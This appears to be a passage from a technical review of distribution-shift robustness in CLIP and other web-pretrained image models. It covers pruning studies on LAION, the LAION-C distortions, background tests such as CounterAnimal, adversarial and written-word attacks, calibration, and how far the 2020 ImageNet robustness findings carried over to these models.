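A drawing in the training data can help a model classify a test image without being a copy of it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, therefore measured how close each test image was to its nearest training image. They used the cosine similarity between image vectors from a CLIP model, which reflects both content and style.

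Similarity to the closest training image predicted accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-copy in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's own test images, of which 0.14% had a near-copy in LAION-400M and 2.67% had one in ImageNet's training set.

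To find out whether close relatives caused CLIP's high accuracy, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained new models from scratch. For a test image tᵢ and a training set D, let

sᵢ(D) = max over x in D of s(tᵢ, x)

where s is the similarity of two images. The team deleted a LAION image x whenever s(tᵢ, x) was greater than sᵢ(ImageNet) for any test image. After this, no test image had a closer relative in LAION than in ImageNet. They started from a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which had about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions so that the closest matches would be equal.

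| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

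Removing training images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The trend for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% accuracy on sketches for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the model trained on the pruned data was still about 31 points above the trend. The lead was about 36 points before pruning, so the similar images accounted for roughly a seventh of it. The results were similar when the team left out the ImageNet images. They concluded that some other property of LAION must explain most of CLIP's performance.

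Mayilvahanan and colleagues explicitly did not claim to have measured performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of image, which would have required finding and removing every sketch from the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, their procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, chairs and most other things. It equalised the distance to the closest training image, but not the number of images just beyond that distance. After pruning, LAION still contained 8.9 million images with at least 90% of the cut-off similarity to an image in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

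### Removing a whole style

A year later, some of the same researchers attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes copies of test images from "domain contamination", where the training data contain images in the test set's style but with different content. The researchers classed images as natural if they preserve fine textures, as renditions if their textures are flat or simplified, and as "ambiguous" if they are mixtures or borderline cases.

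One author labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93%. The team then trained classifiers on part of this sample and set their confidence thresholds to give 98% precision on a validation set. The classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the 200 million LAION images. By this strict count, at least 7.9% of LAION images are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet images. With the ordinary thresholds, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%.

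The team trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on five natural test sets and seven rendition sets, which included ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and several styles from DomainNet:

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

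Training without renditions nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. The 22.0% figure overstates accuracy on renditions, because test sets such as ImageNet-R contain some ordinary photographs. On versions of the test sets without those photographs, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% and the one trained on random LAION images scored 39.6%. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs within that range did not close the gap.

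Effective robustness showed the same split. Averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on natural images fell most of the way back to the trend for ImageNet classifiers, but on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet they were as far above it as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

The comparison is imperfect because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in the natural images and the renditions. They also discarded the ambiguous images, which made up almost 64% of LAION at the strict thresholds. Some of these mix a photograph with a drawing and might be especially useful for learning to connect the two. But the models trained on natural images did as well as the others on photographs, so the filtering did not make them worse in general. The natural-image classifier had a precision of 95% on a separate test sample, so a few million unsuitable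 images may have remained, which would tend to hide the effect of training only on natural images.

### Why the two pruning studies agree

The 2024 experiment explains the 2023 result. The team ran its new classifiers on the earlier pruned dataset and found at least 11 million renditions still in it. These were drawings, paintings and cartoons of all kinds of things, but they were no longer close to any test image. A model can evidently learn from them how objects look in a drawing, and so recognise a drawing of a dog without having trained on a very similar one. It learns much less about drawings from photographs alone.

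Kempf and colleagues' results fall in between, since training on other styles made their models more accurate on sketches. A model can improve on a style missing from its training data if the data includes related styles. Photographs also help somewhat. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

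The share of renditions in LAION also matters for interpreting the two-variable baseline. Shi and colleagues assumed that ImageNet and their web test sets were closer to each other than either was to a set of sketches. That is reasonable for a typical LAION image, but if their held-out LAION images resembled the rest, around one in ten was a rendition. Accuracy on that test set would then partly measure accuracy on drawings, which helps explain why it predicted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy so much better than ImageNet accuracy did.

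Domain contamination does not explain CLIP's lead on photographs. Neither LAION nor ImageNet contained near-copies of ObjectNet images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely the two datasets' nearest images matched those in ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V2. Removing renditions from the training data did not reduce CLIP's lead on photographs. This is the best evidence from these studies that web training can improve generalization without supplying training images that are closer to the test images.

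The web may still simply contain more images like those in ObjectNet. Even after pruning, LAION had about 1.6 million images with at least 90% of the cut-off similarity to an ObjectNet image, compared with 52,000 in ImageNet. An ObjectNet version of the renditions experiment would have to remove every photograph of a household object at an odd angle or in an odd place. Training on the natural-image set cannot settle the question, because all photographs count as one domain in that set.

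### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

Researchers can also make test images that are unlikely to be in the training data, instead of removing familiar images from it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) do this with synthetic shifts in *LAION-C*. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on anything new, because blur, noise and heavy JPEG compression are common online. They easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions.

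LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation images:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips of the image and displaces its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent vertical line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
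- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair, so that people can take the same test. Each category has 273 source images, which gives about 131,000 distorted images in total.

Li and colleagues give two further reasons why LAION-C may be more unfamiliar than ImageNet-C. Models perform worse on it, and its images are further from LAION's by a standard statistical distance between sets of image features (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). The worse performance is weak evidence, because the team tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard Vision Transformer scored no better than chance. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole datasets, so LAION could still contain some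 similar images.

They tested 58 models, many of which had trained on web data and then on ImageNet. One large Vision Transformer, pretrained with CLIP's method on LAION-2B, illustrates both sides of the dispute. The team tested it as it was and again after training it on about 336,000 images with the same distortions:

| | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted images | 99.8% | 99.2% |
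| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Averaged over the six distortions, the model scored 57%, compared with about 6% for guessing, so it could already handle distortions it had probably never trained on. Training on them raised the score to 88%, a gain of about 30 points even for a model pretrained on two billion images.

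Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, viewing each image for 2.5 seconds and completing 11,400 trials in total. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best models and the best people did about equally well, with people ahead on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. The comparison favors the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. Still, in studies from a few years earlier, people had comfortably beaten every model. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Li and colleagues suspect that the models get some answers right by using background pixels, among other cues.

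LAION-C concludes that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, and have not merely been trained on more kinds of distortion. The results support this, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from web data, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training method. Most of the web-trained models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence about the zero-shot models that started the debate.

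### What each side can still claim

People who need to classify sketches are better off with CLIP than with an ImageNet classifier of the same ImageNet accuracy. Choosing a different baseline changes the effective robustness of these models but not their accuracy, and it makes no difference to these users whether the model learned from other sketches. Training on a broad sample of photographs and drawings is a sensible way to prepare a model for the range of images people will give it.

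The claim that web training teaches a model to handle images unlike those in its training data needs more evidence, and results so far are mixed. The evidence from renditions is mostly negative, since web-trained models' lead largely disappears without renditions in the training data. The evidence from unusual photographs is better, because the lead remained. Results on LAION-C's distortions are also more favorable, though no experiment there isolated the effect of web data.

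From the start, OpenAI's team took CLIP's poor result on MNIST as a sign that the model does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead works around it. This approach assumes that a large and varied enough training set will leave almost nothing out of distribution, an assumption the team called naive.

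## Which robustness findings carried over to web-pretrained models

Besides losing accuracy on newly collected photographs, ImageNet classifiers make more mistakes on blurred or noisy images, rely heavily on textures and backgrounds, and can give a wrong answer after changes too small for a person to notice. CLIP could have all of these other weaknesses and still lead on the ImageNet variants, so each one needs its own test.

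### Image corruptions

Taori and colleagues had found that networks built to withstand corruptions gained little on natural shifts. CLIP is the reverse case, with large gains on natural shifts and little or none on corruptions. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compared four CLIP models with supervised ImageNet models that have the same type of encoder, and averaged their accuracy over 15 of ImageNet-C's corruptions:

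| Encoder | Clean images, supervised | Clean images, CLIP | Corrupted images, supervised | Corrupted images, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 62.3% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 50.8% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 68.4% | 60.1% | 43.9% |

The supervised models are 15 to 16 points more accurate than CLIP on clean images and 10 to 16 points more accurate on corrupted ones. The paper counts the gap on corrupted images as a significant drop in robustness for CLIP, but it also describes the two groups' effective robustness as comparable. Corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by 5.0 for the supervised ResNet-50 and 4.1 for CLIP's version, and by 3.5 for the supervised ViT-B/16 and 2.8 for CLIP's. By this measure, CLIP holds up slightly better. Its relative robustness is still clearly negative, so the supervised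 models are the better choice for blurred or noisy images.

The CLIP ResNet-50 that trails by 12 points on corrupted images leads by 25 points on ImageNet-R, a natural shift consisting of renditions such as paintings. But CLIP did worse than the supervised model on Stylized ImageNet, which uses software to give photographs the textures of paintings. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 25.8%, compared with 36.4% for the supervised model.

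The paper suggests that CLIP's training data may lack images like these. But Li and colleagues found similar images in LAION, so such images may be too rare or too mild for a model to learn much from them.

More recent models also lose accuracy under everyday image edits. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested nine edits at several strengths on a zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and on DINOv2, a Meta model that learned from 142 million images without captions or labels. They used the largest DINOv2 model with a linear probe:

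| | CLIP, zero-shot | DINOv2, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited ImageNet images | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast changes | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Averaged over all nine edits, CLIP lost 4.5 points of accuracy and DINOv2 lost 1.9. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the DINOv2 model is larger and its probe was trained on ImageNet's labels. The test also did not include an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Corruptions therefore still reduce accuracy, but these results do not show whether web pretraining makes the losses larger or smaller.

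Liu and colleagues also measured how far an edit moves the vector that a model computes for an image. They took the vectors of the original and its edited versions and found the smallest ball that contains them all. If f(P(x, k)) is the vector of image x after edit P at strength k, the measure is the smallest radius r for which some centre c satisfies

‖ f(P(x, k)) − c ‖ ≤ r for every strength k

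A radius of 0 means that the edit does not change the vector. With the same ViT-L/14 architecture, neither kind of pretraining was steadier in every case. DINOv2 had a smaller average radius than CLIP under JPEG compression (0.038 compared with 0.084) but a larger one under defocus blur (0.146 compared with 0.108).

Larger CLIP models generally had larger radii than smaller ones, but this does not make them worse at classifying corrupted images, because an image's vector can move further and still be closest to the right caption. In the earlier benchmark, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 26.7% with a ResNet-50 to 41.4% with a ResNet that needs about 16 times as much compute to run.

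Training can reduce this sensitivity. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet images to give compressed and uncompressed versions of an image similar vectors, with a penalty for moving the vectors of unedited images. Afterward, compression changed the vectors less, and zero-shot accuracy on unedited images barely changed. Researchers had used the same kind of targeted remedy on supervised networks.

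Zero-shot CLIP classifies 88% of handwritten digits correctly, a lower accuracy than logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, achieves on the raw pixels. Like earlier networks, CLIP can therefore fail on simple images of an unfamiliar kind, even though web-pretrained models performed fairly well on some of LAION-C's distortions.

### Comparisons with strong supervised models

OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy, but by 2023 there were much better supervised models. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared two of these with two CLIP models of the same size. Each pair had a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The supervised models had trained on the full ImageNet and then on the usual 1,000 classes, and reached 85.5% ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP models had trained on LAION-400M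 and scored 67.0% and 66.3% zero-shot.

The supervised models were more accurate on most of the shifted sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. CLIP won on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The pilot benchmark has figures for a similar comparison:

| Test set | ViT-B/32, supervised | ViT-B/32, CLIP | ViT-B/16, supervised | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.2% | 55.7% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
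| ImageNet-A | 33.6% | 31.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| ObjectNet | 43.8% | 43.6% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.6% | 42.4% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 44.7% | 69.3% | 50.9% | 77.8% |

In these figures, only CLIP's ResNets beat their supervised counterparts on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2. The benchmark's summary reports this result for CLIP in general, but the supervised Vision Transformers match or beat CLIP's on most of the photographic sets and clearly trail only on sketches and renditions.

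This is consistent with CLIP's high effective robustness, because the supervised models start more than 15 points ahead on ImageNet. But it means that most of CLIP's practical advantage on photographs disappears once a supervised model is good enough. Vishniakov and colleagues also point out that the shifted sets use the same classes the supervised models were trained on, and that CLIP models trained on more data do better.

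They report one result in CLIP's favour that needs some care. ImageNet-X is a set of labels that mark how an ImageNet test photo departs from the usual, for example in pose, lighting or texture. For each factor, they computed

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photos with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

CLIP had lower ratios than the supervised models, so these factors seemed to affect it less, but a model that makes more errors overall also tends to have a lower ratio. On the invented line used earlier, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6, a model with 85.5% ID accuracy has 76.4% OOD accuracy, and one with 67% has 52.7%. Their error ratios are 1.63 and 1.43, although both models are on the line.

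In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) avoid this problem by comparing models with a fitted trend. They plotted accuracy on photos with each of ten ImageNet-X factors against overall accuracy, for 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 other ImageNet models. At a given overall accuracy, CLIP did better on six factors: unusual colours, shapes and textures, objects larger or smaller than usual, and unusual subcategories of a class. It did worse on unusual poses and objects partly in view, and followed much the same trend as the others on unusual backgrounds.

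The advantage on texture is consistent with the results of another test. Researchers found in 2018 that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues, CLIP training raised the share of decisions based on shape by 7 and 12 percentage points for the two architectures. The highest share was still only 46.4%, so both CLIP models relied on texture more often than shape. Web data is not the only way to reduce this bias, since a supervised Vision Transformer with 22 billion weights had made 87% of its decisions by shape in earlier work.

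Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens CLIP's preference for shape until it is similar to that of other models pretrained on large datasets. Fine-tuned models also move back towards the linear trend, but this does not establish that either change causes the other.

### Backgrounds

The strongest claim that CLIP has its own weakness concerns backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that existing test sets target the misleading patterns that ImageNet models learn and may miss the ones in web data, so they built CounterAnimal to find patterns that mislead CLIP.

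They downloaded 300 to 800 photos per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, using animal names from ImageNet. After discarding unclear photos, they labelled each background by hand as water, snow, grass or one of 11 other types. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then classified the photos among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The team kept animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Photos with the background on which it did best became the "easy" group, and photos with the one on which it did worst became the "hard" group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. A few examples show how large the differences can be for the CLIP model that chose them:

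| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Every other CLIP model that the team tested also did worse on the hard group. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fall:

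| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photos) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points | 2.5 |
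| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, heavily filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data make CLIP more robust to misleading backgrounds, while more data alone does not. Much of this improvement seems to be simply higher accuracy. In all 17 models other than the ViT-B/32 ones, misleading backgrounds reduce the odds of a correct prediction by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, with no clear pattern by model size or training data. On this scale, a drop from 73% to 53% is about the same as a drop from 91% to 81%. Most of the larger models seem to have moved up a linear trend, gaining no more robustness than their higher accuracy would predict.

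CounterAnimal also has the same selection problem as ImageNet-A, except that its photos were chosen for the mistakes of a CLIP model. That model's odds of a correct answer fall the most between the two groups of photos, followed by those of the three other models with the same encoder. Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP between the groups. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, but it does little to show that CLIP relies more on backgrounds in general, because the dataset has no photos chosen for the mistakes of ImageNet models. The team acknowledge that they deliberately biased the dataset towards CLIP.

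Choosing photos by background can also change how the animal looks. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, for example, while a vulture in a tree is perched. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP is relatively weak on unusual poses, so some of the drop may come from pose rather than from the water or sky.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) pursue this objection in *Concept Regions Matter*. They group an image's patches into regions with similar features, prevent CLIP from using each region in turn, and measure how much this weakens the match between the image and the class name. CLIP's answer should depend most on the regions whose loss weakens the match most, so they check whether those regions lie on the animal or the background.

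CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors, respectively, to the background. Those background errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photos and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the errors over the whole dataset.

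These figures describe only CLIP's mistakes, so they cannot rule out that it relies on backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues show CLIP correctly identifying a water ouzel, a small bird of fast streams, from the water. If the same bird were photographed on a lawn, CLIP would have to identify it from the bird alone and might confuse it with a similar species. The method would count this as an error about the bird, although the missing water caused it.

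*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the effect of backgrounds more directly by removing them from CounterAnimal's photos. The gap between the groups stayed at about 10 points for one strong CLIP model and 6 for another, with or without the backgrounds. The paper concludes that backgrounds alone cannot explain these gaps. Differences in pose, distance or lighting are plausible alternatives.

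Other tests, which change the background but not the object, show that CLIP does depend on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tested CLIP in 2022 on Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised waterbirds in 88.3% of images with water backgrounds but only 70.1% with land backgrounds. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

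Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a larger test of this kind. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put every object in 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The editing may have altered some objects or left visible traces, which would exaggerate the effect, but an average loss this large is hard to explain if backgrounds hardly matter.

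It is less clear whether CLIP depends on backgrounds more than supervised models do. On ImageNet-X the two groups followed similar trends. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing images of a class from images that only contain something associated with it. Its test images included 50 known artefacts of particular datasets as well as cases found in CLIP. The ranking seems to depend on which model's weaknesses the test targets, just as effective robustness depends on which model's training data is used for the ID test.

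### Adversarial changes and written words

The pilot benchmark also tested adversarial examples, in which each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A standard attack with full knowledge of the network reduced both the CLIP and supervised models to roughly 2% accuracy or less. Attacks that used only the output probabilities affected the two groups differently. Under one of these, the supervised ViT-B/16 kept 75.5% accuracy and CLIP kept 42.8%, a gap about twice as large as on clean images.

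CLIP did relatively well against one kind of attack, in which adversarial images made for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 were reused on other models. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 54.3% on these images and the supervised ResNet-50 scored 56.2%, although CLIP was 16 points behind on clean images. Reused attacks probably work best on networks similar to the one they were made for. CLIP loses this protection if the attacker makes the images using a CLIP-like model instead.

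Later vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found that small image changes reduced the accuracy of both LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama lost less accuracy, even though it was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images.

CLIP's training on captions also created a weakness that supervised classifiers barely have. Because the model learns to connect pictures with words, written words inside a picture can mislead it. To test this, the pilot benchmark wrote the name of a random wrong class in eight places on every ImageNet test image:

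| Encoder | Supervised accuracy | CLIP accuracy | How often CLIP gave the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.0% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

The supervised models gave the written answer in at most 0.03% of cases. Their accuracy still fell by a few points, presumably because the text covered part of the object. *From What to How* also found CLIP much worse than linear classifiers at handling text in images. CLIP also struggled with class names that have two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, because zero-shot CLIP is given only the word, while a supervised network learns the intended meaning from labelled photos. Larger CLIP models and more detailed prompts reduced these failures, though the effect of prompts varied.

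### Regularities among web-pretrained models

CLIP models depart from the ImageNet trend but form linear trends of their own. Tu and colleagues found a separate line for each training source on all ten ImageNet-X factors. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION all followed the same line, and models trained on OpenAI's data followed another. This matches the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of ImageNet or CIFAR-10 stay on the same line as models trained on the full dataset.

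At equal overall accuracy, models trained on LAION data did better on unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual backgrounds and poses. Using fewer prompts made five CLIP models less accurate, but they stayed on their trend line for the one factor the team checked.

Accuracy also predicts how well a zero-shot CLIP model can detect images that belong to none of its classes. This relationship was strong among models from the same source and weaker among supervised models. It disappeared among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and some of these models became worse at detection as they became better at classification.

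Findings on calibration are less consistent. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An earlier study had found CLIP to be well calibrated, but it mostly used OpenAI's models. Tu and colleagues found that some models trained on LAION data were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models, and Vishniakov and colleagues found their two LAION models overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

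Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all of a model's class scores by one number, chosen on held-out images so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Earlier research had found that such corrections often stop working under distribution shift. For CLIP, however, a correction fitted on half of ImageNet's validation set also improved calibration on shifted sets such as ImageNet-A. After temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The earlier finding about such corrections is one of the few negative findings that seem not to apply to zero-shot CLIP.

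Liu and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on the edited versions of a single image falls roughly linearly as the radius of the ball around those versions grows. A line fitted on half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with little error. Measuring the radius requires no labels, so the method could flag images on which a model is likely to be unreliable, although fitting the line still requires labelled examples.

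### Status of the earlier findings

| Finding about ImageNet classifiers | Original evidence | Status for web-pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy along a line | ImageNet models on natural shifts | Holds within a training source, with different lines for different sources |
| More data from the same source does not raise a model above its line | Random subsets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Holds for LAION subsets on ImageNet-X |
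| Robustness to corruptions and to natural shifts are largely separate | Interventions tested by Taori and colleagues | Holds: CLIP gained greatly on natural shifts and little on corruptions |
| Corruptions reduce accuracy | ImageNet-C | Holds, including in tests from 2026 |
| Networks classify by texture more than shape | Images with conflicting cues, 2018 | Weaker in zero-shot CLIP, but fine-tuning on ImageNet strengthens it again |
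| Networks rely on backgrounds | Objects in unusual surroundings | Holds, but no fair test shows whether CLIP relies on them more or less than supervised models do |
| Small adversarial changes cause mistakes | Attacks on supervised networks | Holds, and written words are an additional weakness of CLIP |
| Calibration fitted on ID data often fails under shift | Supervised networks | Less of a problem for zero-shot CLIP after temperature scaling |

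## What the episode shows about extrapolating robustness findings

Most findings from the 2020 research on ImageNet classifiers still hold in some form for web-pretrained models. CLIP's results contradicted a forecast that combined four claims, but later evidence supports three of them and half of the fourth.

### Four claims from 2020

The best-known claim is that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (ID accuracy) predicts accuracy on a shifted test set (OOD accuracy). This has held up for models trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* found that even CLIP models stay close to the trend if their training images come from ImageNet. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that grow gradually stronger, offers more recent support. Larger networks lost less accuracy on it, but in DeiT3, a family of Vision Transformers,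 they did slightly worse, if anything, than smaller networks at equal ID accuracy. The correlation between network size and the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy doesn't predict was −0.358.

The claim fails only for someone who drops the words "trained on ImageNet". A definition from Miller and colleagues shows where those words belong. Two distributions and a family of models M have the "correlation property" if some fixed increasing function γ satisfies

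| γ(acc₁(f)) − acc₂(f) | ≤ α for every model f in M

where α is the largest error allowed. A trend therefore belongs to a pair of test distributions and a family of models together. Reading the 2020 result as a fact about image classifiers in general means letting M include models that nobody had tested.

Taori and colleagues also claimed that robustness interventions rarely beat the trend. This too has held for models trained only on ImageNet, apart from the exceptions on renditions and video that they reported themselves. They pointed to a similar result from research on domain generalization, where the training data comes from several sources and is labelled by source. In a comparison of eight specialised algorithms, none improved on ordinary training. WiSE-FT produces models above the trend, but it starts from a model pretrained on other data and preserves some of that model's robustness.

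The claim that more data from the same source doesn't help is the best supported of the four. The evidence first came from random subsets of ImageNet and now also includes subsets of LAION.

The remaining claim, that more diverse data helps slightly with diminishing returns, underestimated how much it can help. The Instagram models of 2020 trained on about 780 times as many images as ImageNet contains and gained roughly 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. CLIP trained on only about 310 times as many and gained 5.9 points. Nobody could have predicted this by plotting robustness against the number of images, because the larger dataset gave the smaller gain.

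The timing of the measurements may be part of the explanation. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, points out that researchers commonly studied and released models with other pretraining data only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 drops to 0.1 points after a linear probe. The small gains found in 2020 may therefore reflect fine-tuning as much as the data.

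Whether CLIP was the "new algorithmic idea" that Taori and colleagues expected depends partly on what counts as one. The contrastive loss seems to add little robustness by itself, but it let a model learn from messy captions that an ordinary classifier could hardly use.

### What the extrapolation assumed

Extending the 2020 findings to the next generation of models requires some premises that nobody had to spell out at the time:

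- The tested models are representative of future ones.
- Whatever the tested models have in common, above all their training source, will stay the same.
- Researchers understand the mechanism behind the trend well enough to know when it will stop.

The 204 models looked like a very broad sample, and in some respects they were. The trouble is easier to see if one lists their features separately:

| Feature | Variation in the 2020 study | Later evidence that it moves models off the line |
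|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Wide, from AlexNet to EfficientNet | None |
| Number of ImageNet images | Down to a thirty-second of the training set | None |
| Source of the images | Some of the 30 models with extra data, which also differed in much else | Strong |
| Last stage of training | Usually ImageNet's labels | Strong |
| Captions instead of class labels | Hardly any | Little effect when the images are ImageNet's |

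The study thoroughly varied architecture and dataset size, which turned out not to matter, but barely varied the image source and the last stage of training, which mattered a great deal. Its forecast assumed that models would continue to share a training source, and the sample was unrepresentative only because that assumption failed. The forecast would have done well if the next generation had consisted of Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet.

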